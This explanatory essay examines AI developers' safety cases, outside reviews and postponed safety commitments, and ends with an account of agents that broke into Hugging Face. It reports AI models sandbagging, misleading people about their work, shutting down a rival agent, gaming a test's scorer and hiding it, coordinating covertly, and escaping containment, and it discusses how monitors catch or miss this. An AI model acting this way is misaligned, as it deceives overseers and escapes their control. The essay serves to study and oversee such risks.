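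For the first step, DeepMind compared the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be that skilled to succeed. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model did not do well enough to be a concern. It considered three threat models, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions.

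Requiring two abilities gives the argument some redundancy. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has the necessary stealth and a 10% chance that it has the necessary awareness. If the two possibilities are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model that deliberately does badly on tests (sandbagging) could hide both abilities. Adding a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and hid them raises the total to about 6%.

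### What the reviewers could not find

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument as if it had to support a decision to deploy the model. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but was not otherwise involved.

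The reviewers praised DeepMind's argument for making a clear main claim that avoided the harder problem of proving alignment. They also praised its thoughtful tests, which DeepMind had published for others to use. Compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, the argument was open about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weaknesses. The reviewers found so many gaps partly because DeepMind had written an argument precise enough to check.

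Most of the gaps concerned scope. DeepMind's diagram of the argument claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the accompanying text usually refers only to severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader claim on purpose, expecting oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. This raised several questions that they could not answer from the paper:

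| Question | What the reviewers found |
| --- | --- |
| How bad is "severe" harm? | No threshold. They adopted their own: over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident |
| What is the system? | Possibly the language model alone, possibly also its tools, long-term memory and supporting software |
| Where will people use it? | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
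| How long does the case hold? | For "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit |
| Does it cover mistakes? | Unclear |
| Does it cover human misuse combined with scheming? | Unclear |
| What was it for? | Either a deployment decision or research |

Where people will use the model affects how strong the evidence needs to be. Google runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business, so a model with access to the code for these products could do far more damage than one confined to a research team. Car engineers decide how rigorous to be by asking how severe a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether someone could control it. Barrett and colleagues asked the same questions and concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour.

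Misuse combined with misalignment is easy to miss because DeepMind's safety policy puts the two in separate categories. Suppose a dishonest employee asks an internal AI agent to weaken a security check, and the agent weakens several others without being asked. The employee has supplied the access and the cover story, so the agent needs less stealth than it would alone. A team studying misuse might assume that the model only follows instructions, while a team studying scheming might assume that every human is trying to stop the model. Each team could then judge its own half of the scenario unlikely, and nobody would assess the two together.

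The reviewers could judge only what DeepMind had published, and the company may have kept a hazard log or system description private. Their standard may also be too strict if DeepMind meant the case as research. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create the method they applied, so some of the faults they list are departures from the format they prefer. The missing definitions are more serious, because without them two careful readers could disagree about whether an accident would prove the case wrong.

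### Two disasters that needed no stealth

Barrett and colleagues also challenged the first step of DeepMind's argument, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with employees, and they offered two counter-examples to the claim.

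On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the normal checks failed to catch one bad change to a powerful system, even though nobody at either company was hiding anything.

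Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it was not severe harm by their definition, but CrowdStrike's outage clearly was. If the checks can miss an honest mistake that nobody tried to hide, they could also miss a deliberate flaw that looks like one. Both incidents are therefore relevant to DeepMind's case, even though they were accidents and the case concerns a model that intends harm.

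The counter-examples do not refute the whole argument, because a model might still need situational awareness to work out which change would do the most damage. If so, the safety case can still hold, but only if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that awareness. In the invented example above, the chance that the model has everything it needs would rise from 1% to 10%, even without any sandbagging.

The evidence on situational awareness was too weak for the argument that relied on it. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model could not reliably do the specific tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They reached the same verdict on stealth. To judge strength, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They published no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented.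 If a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails half the time because the tests are narrow or it is sandbagging, then a failure is less than twice as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for routes to harm that needed neither ability. In some, staff rely too heavily on AI and let their own checks weaken, which benefits a later model. In others, someone uses an unreliable model outside the conditions in which it is safe. A safety case about scheming may reasonably exclude such failures, but then another document has to cover them, and DeepMind's paper does not identify one.

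DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument but said it expected the case to hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the doubts as residual risks. But DeepMind did not estimate the size of those risks or explain why they were acceptable, so readers cannot tell whether it weighed and accepted each doubt or planned to return to it.

### Anthropic's layered argument

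*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the Anthropic models in use that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company now publishes periodic reports on several threat models. The second, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and describes the situation on 15 July. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

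Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, it did so because of how the models behaved in deliberately extreme tests. For example, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down an agent competing with it for resources.

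The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, and their wording shows how confident the company is in each part of the argument:

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to act covertly | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Misalignment it knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown severe misalignment that affects everything a model does | Very unlikely |
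| Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Safeguards against unknown misalignment that affects everything | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| The list of threats | Sufficient |
| Misalignment that someone has deliberately built in | Risk is low |

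DeepMind's case depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's case also covers what its models are inclined to do and whether the company would stop them, so if one argument fails, it can rely on the others. Anthropic also argues explicitly that its list of threats is sufficient, whereas Barrett and colleagues found no argument in DeepMind's paper that its three threat models were complete.

The safeguards are weakest in the most dangerous scenario, in which a model is secretly misaligned in everything it does. Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. Most of the reassurance about this scenario therefore has to come from the claims that such misalignment is very unlikely and that the models could not do much covertly.

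Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker findings, which concern its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the tests of current models depend on the same ability to detect it. Both findings could therefore be wrong together, which weakens the combined case, because weaker findings can add up to a strong one when they are independent.

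Anthropic names four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. They might also recognise tests more often than it thinks, or be misaligned in ways that are unusually hard to find. Any of these could weaken several of the eight claims at once.

### METR's reasons for agreeing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. It accepts donations and takes no payment from developers, but they do give it access to their models. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section's argument about misalignment.

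Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

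The second of these judgements matters more for deferral. If a method would produce a rating of "low" whether or not the risk was low, a developer could repeat the assessment every six months and still not find out that the risk had risen.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and its comments did not change the conclusions. The reviewers were therefore free to disagree, but they relied on the company's own account of its evidence.

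Anthropic's risk report contains some evidence that safeguards can fail unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to another disclosure, a gap in the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and anyone who relied on the filters during that time had only partial protection. The company deserves credit for publishing both cases.

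### Why a conclusion based on limited capability expires

A model can commit catastrophic sabotage only if it is able to, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. A developer can argue that the risk is low because at least one of these conditions is unlikely to be met. In the invented examples below, two developers report the same risk for different reasons.

| | Relies on limited capability | Relies on alignment and safeguards |
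| --- | --- | --- |
| Model is capable of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Model is inclined to do it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Safeguards fail | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Risk | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Risk once a successor is certainly capable | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first developer's risk rises a thousandfold with the next capable model, even though its training and monitoring are as good as before, while the second developer's risk only doubles. The second column is optimistic, because real safeguards would probably also get worse as models became better at evading them, but the contrast would remain.

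AI developers are trying to improve many of the abilities that would make scheming dangerous. As Barrett and colleagues note, a useful agent needs to understand its own situation. Planning and creativity help it do its job, but they would also help it find ways to act unobserved. Even an ordinary chatbot works better if it can model what the user believes, and deception requires the same ability. A safety case that relies on a model lacking these abilities will therefore stop being valid if the developer succeeds in making its products more useful.

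The abilities in question have recently been improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's roughly 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this estimate came from informal polls, and people judge their own productivity poorly.

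METR's misalignment review appeared on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date that Anthropic's report described. At 1.9 times the old pace, those 14 weeks equal about six months of progress at the earlier rate (the confidence interval runs from five to nine months). Anthropic also finished training a Model 3 in August or September and a Model 4 in September or October, so by the time outsiders published their agreement about the July models, the company had at least one newer model that the agreement did not cover. Benchmarks do not measure a talent for sabotage, so these figures cannot show how much the risk increased, but they do show that a finding of limited capability needs checking every few months.

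DeepMind's four-month limit looks sensible in this light, but it was fixed. If DeepMind's progress had sped up as Anthropic's did, four months would bring as much change as nearly eight did before. DeepMind also assumed that a model scoring below its warning level would have no dangerous successor before the next scheduled tests. Barrett and colleagues instead recommend ending a safety case's validity early when a measurable condition is met, such as a jump in test scores, a new version or a wider set of users.

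A developer could in principle renew its conclusion with each model, and to some extent this has happened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low partly because the model's capabilities were limited. But renewing the conclusion requires tests that can still detect such limits. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them.

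Reviewers may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes in response. A warning threshold should give people time to act before the danger arrives, which it can't do if they learn months later that a model may have passed it.

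The public has less evidence than METR does. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal but acknowledged that it made METR's work harder to check.

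This secrecy may be justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could itself increase risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise. The developer would state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. METR's report comes fairly close, because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

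### What each document covers, accepts and defers

The two documents differ in how clearly they separate the scenarios they cover from those they exclude, accept or defer.

| | DeepMind's case, 2025 | Anthropic's misalignment section, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | Severe harm by a misaligned model in internal use, through sabotage of code, research or decisions | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models in internal and external use, as of 15 July 2026 |
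| Excluded | Not settled for mistakes, or for misuse combined with scheming | Harm short of catastrophe, and matters listed as outside the section's scope |
| Accepted | Apparently, the doubts that DeepMind lists itself | A "low" overall risk, including low expected harm from known misalignment |
| Deferred | Models beyond the immediate successors or the four-month limit | Models finished after the coverage date |
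| Does the document say which? | Partly. It lists doubts without saying whether DeepMind accepted or postponed them | Mostly. It gives a date, a rating, limitations and exclusions, but some of the evidence is secret |

Anthropic's document is better on this measure, and it is more than a year newer. Its coverage date is especially useful because readers can see at once that Model 3 is outside the assessment. DeepMind's time limit has the same purpose, but readers would have to decide what counts as an immediate successor before they could say exactly which model falls outside it.

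Giving a date for the evidence does not set a date for the next decision, however. Anthropic can use a new model internally before a report on it appears. In its June progress report, METR (2026) preferred periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments tied to the release of one model. Periodic assessments would at least include unreleased models, though on a six-month schedule a company could finish, use and replace a model between two reports.

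### How much a safety case should have to cover

Critics disagree about how these documents should change. Some people outside the field think developers already spend too much effort on exotic disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have long challenged apocalyptic environmental claims, argues that analysts should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less dramatic than either side expects.

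One view is that likelihood should decide which scenarios get attention, much as the NRC argues for nuclear plants, so criminals who are using the models now should come before an AI takeover. But ranking scenarios this way requires reliable frequencies, which AI developers lack, and low probability estimates may depend on assumptions just as doubtful as those behind high ones.

Taken seriously, the argument from likelihood could broaden these safety cases. Harmful mistakes by AI agents are surely more common than successful schemes, and the CrowdStrike outage shows how expensive an ordinary mistake can be. Yet DeepMind's case leaves the risk from such mistakes unresolved. The two writers also accept that software doesn't have to be autonomous or self-aware to do terrible damage.

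Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes extreme risks seriously but thinks companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases (thorough arguments that the risk is very low) in the time they have. Demanding such a case from a company in a race may only teach its staff to claim more assurance than they have. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. On this view, it is more useful for a company to make a partial argument and state its doubts openly, because the government and the public can then see how much risk it is taking.

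METR's review gives this position some support. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning, which tells a reader more than a pass or a fail would. But even if a developer honestly reports a 2% chance of catastrophe, somebody still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and the company may go ahead. At present, the developer usually makes that decision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more powerful AI, objects that current frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. Two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argued in 2024 that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have underperformed deliberately,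 or the testers may have used the wrong prompt or tools. Showing that a model can't do something therefore requires an upper bound. On this view, listing limitations does little good if the document still ends by calling the risk "low", because people will remember that word.

This is a strong objection to DeepMind's second step, and Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experience with other industries. They argue that when nobody understands how a system works, tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. The objection has less force against a best guess. METR could make one about the July models without a strict upper bound, just as an engineer can judge without one that a particular bridge will probably hold. Its review is uncomfortable to read because of the gap between "probably" and "confidently", which matters more as the possible harm grows.

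Safety engineers want AI developers to adopt more safety practices from other industries. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI developers mostly write safety cases after finishing a model, and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers also test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating collisions with birds, but the engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and the tests are one part of the argument. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

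They also want the analysis to include the organisation. One proposal for AI safety cases implies that arguments about a company's culture are useful only for models with limited abilities. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse may be true, because a more capable and less transparent model depends more on the people around it. Barrett and colleagues agree, and note that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about how a company works as well as its product. Such evidence might reveal failures like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters, which no test of a model's abilities would have found.

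The main objection to this broader analysis is the time it would take. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for one round of comments on one argument about one kind of danger, and they acknowledge that companies under commercial pressure would want something faster. A hazard analysis of everything a general-purpose model might do at Google would take far longer, and the model might be obsolete before anyone finished. However, much of the reviewers' time went into reconstructing information DeepMind could have supplied, such as a description of the system and a list of routes to harm. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going further.

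## What became of assessments that AI developers postponed

AI developers postpone much of their safety work on purpose. Each leading company publishes a safety framework, a policy that explains how it will handle severe risks. These frameworks mostly require protection against dangers that a model already poses or soon will, and postpone work on more distant dangers until a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. All three have since rewritten theirs, so readers can compare versions to see what became of the postponed work.

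### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to introduce a safeguard or carry out an assessment once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make dangerous weapons. If a model passes that threshold, the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies share a stronger version, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

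The best argument for these commitments is that they direct effort to where the risk is. Suppose a developer can imagine ten dangers, each with a 1 in 5 chance of becoming real within two years. Preparing for all ten would take five times as much work as preparing for the two it should expect. Waiting can also lead to better safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic's models were little more than chat programs, and the company could not have designed good safeguards then for agents that browse the web and run code.

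A fixed trigger also helps prevent managers from deciding before every launch that this model is probably fine and that the next one will need more work. They have to follow a rule that they set before they had a finished product to sell. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function".

The trigger has to come early enough for the developer to respond, though. If a developer tests its models every three months, needs a month to interpret the results and needs five more to build the safeguards, the threshold must be at least nine months of progress below the dangerous level. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, that much progress would take less than five months.

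### The safety levels that Anthropic left undefined

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023 it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The 2023 policy did commit Anthropic to defining the capabilities that called for ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before it trained any ASL-3 model.

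The method worked fairly well at ASL-3. The deployment standard mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons made by people with modest resources. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

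In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still described ASL-4 and higher levels as "largely undefined". It said that one company might be unable to implement the strong measures it had in mind. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose and restructured the whole policy instead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of notes on the safety levels.

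Version 3.0 includes some of what a definition of ASL-4 would have contained. It maps capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic believes the whole industry should adopt, but these are recommendations to all developers, not requirements on Anthropic.

The undefined levels also affected security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, did not require ASL-3 security to withstand state attackers who single out the company or sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can obtain, lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. The policy left protection against the most capable attackers to later levels, so the trigger for that protection required a standard that Anthropic had not written.

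By 2026 Anthropic had a stronger reason for the delay. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap addresses both exclusions. Its goals include ambitious research into information security and the use of AI to search company records for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

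### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In the original policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the early wording, which said the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

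Anthropic gave three reasons: capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. Biology illustrates the ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

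Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stops alone may lose its influence while its rivals build the same dangerous model with less care. Anthropic foresaw this difficulty in 2023 but hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time it arrived.

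This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but it also shows a weakness in if-then commitments. A promise to pause requires little sacrifice until the threshold is close, when the company knows most about what it would give up and can still rewrite the promise. A reader in 2023 might reasonably have thought that the pause would apply whatever other companies did.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. It has kept to that schedule so far, publishing the first report with the new policy in February and the second on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. The policy also requires outside review in certain circumstances. The deadlines are real and Anthropic is clearly responsible for meeting them, but an unfavorable report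 does not automatically stop anything.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the decision was independent of any safety incident. The delay shows that a company can pause without having pledged to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted it or insisted on it.

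Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July 2026, bringing the total to nine in under three years, so following any one promise takes patience. The company keeps the old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of them, which makes the history much easier to trace.

### OpenAI's research categories

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into categories. For tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, the company tests each relevant model against two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

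OpenAI placed five further risks in what it called research categories:

- **Long-range autonomy:** working towards a goal for a long time without supervision.
- **Sandbagging:** deliberately doing badly on tests.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** copying itself and surviving without human help.
- **Undermining safeguards:** acting to weaken the controls on it.
- **Nuclear and radiological risks.**

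OpenAI said that these risks could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still developing threat models and tests for them. It would track a risk once the risk met the criteria, but it set no date for checking whether any did.

One criterion for tracking a risk was that it must be measurable. This is partly circular, because a risk can stay untracked for lack of a good test, and building that test is the work OpenAI had postponed. Measurability is a sensible condition for a threshold, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, but it is a poor reason to have no safeguards in the meantime.

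The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's recent models had already reached its "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These policies do not use the framework's thresholds.

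The tracked category for cybersecurity had a threshold that triggered safeguards, which the research categories lacked. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many of the model's training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security standards. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

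Here an if-then commitment worked largely as planned, though the company was also responding to a serious security incident at the time. Even for tracked risks, outsiders may struggle to judge whether the response is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague".

The research categories had no comparable moment. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It includes a risk called loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which overlaps with several of the research categories. However, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it does not appear to have published a new version of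 that framework by early December.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse by people. Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. DeepMind planned to use automated monitoring once a model reached a basic level of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out steps towards a goal, at which it might get around its overseers. DeepMind did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient for stronger models, and left protection against those to further research.

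In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded this part of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to address potential future scenarios in which models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. The framework still called the approach exploratory. Its capability levels for misalignment were "for illustration only" and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so the framework did not specify whether a model that reached one of these levels was acceptable to use.

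The version of 17 April 2026 went further, giving capability levels and a mitigation approach for each type of risk, including misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the update also merged misalignment with the risks from automated AI research and added a section on governance. The analysis judged it an improvement but found the governance section thin, and noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

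DeepMind's treatment of misalignment became more definite with each version, although no deadline required this.

| Postponed work | Trigger | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | A model may have passed the threshold | Activated in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's definition of ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model | Largely undefined in February 2026, then replaced by advice to the industry |
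| Anthropic's protection against insiders and targeted state attacks | A later safety level | Research goals, with no binding standard |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cyber ability | A model may have passed the threshold | Applied from August 2026 |
| OpenAI's five research categories | Meeting the criteria for tracking | Apparently still untracked in the framework |
| DeepMind's treatment of misalignment | A level of instrumental reasoning | Levels and a mitigation approach since April 2026 |

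The company introduced each of the two safeguards that had worked-out thresholds when a model approached the relevant threshold. Progress on the other four depended much more on whether it chose to continue the work.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the frameworks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work in isolation. METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, mainly to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack.

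Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what the investigators learned from the agents' written reasoning. The agents' most common motive for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried many ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

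None of OpenAI's five research categories explicitly included coordination between agents. "Undermining safeguards" came close, and the loss-of-control definition from May 2026 also fits the break-in, since the agents evaded their developer's controls. But both describe the behaviour of a single model. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds also cover only what a single model can do, which leaves out what a thousand copies can do by sharing discoveries.

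A rough calculation shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. A developer who tested it 100 times would have about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

Only one or two of the 1,200 agents are likely to get through if they can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed can tell the others, and all of them may follow. The agents' isolation was therefore a separate safety assumption.

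OpenAI's safeguards also had a gap in timing. The company traced the activity to training runs begun in May and June for research models it never intended to release. A safety check before release could not have caught a model still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools and that the company needed an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

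OpenAI may also have had time to act. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation that Greenblatt cites. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had warnings weeks in advance. This makes the case more like the earlier duct rupture on another Nimrod than a wholly unforeseen event.

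OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about how the agents cooperated but almost none about why the company failed to stop them.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. For models at least as capable as Sol, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving tools. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

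One of the new rules meets all four parts of the test, on a small scale. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has owners, a deadline and a consequence, and the agents' isolation provides protection in the meantime. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in most of the deferrals above, work continues unless someone shows that it should stop.

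OpenAI tested the new system by replaying records of the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their confined environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident.

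A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Monitoring worked on an incident it was not designed around, but containment failed even though OpenAI had strengthened it over the summer.

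By November OpenAI had also started to examine cooperation between agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous exercises in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape their boundaries or reach agents they are supposed to be isolated from. *How we measure alignment*, also from OpenAI, lists a regular test for "unauthorized coordination", which checks whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. The scenario had been absent from OpenAI's assessments about five months earlier, and became a routine part of them only after it had happened.

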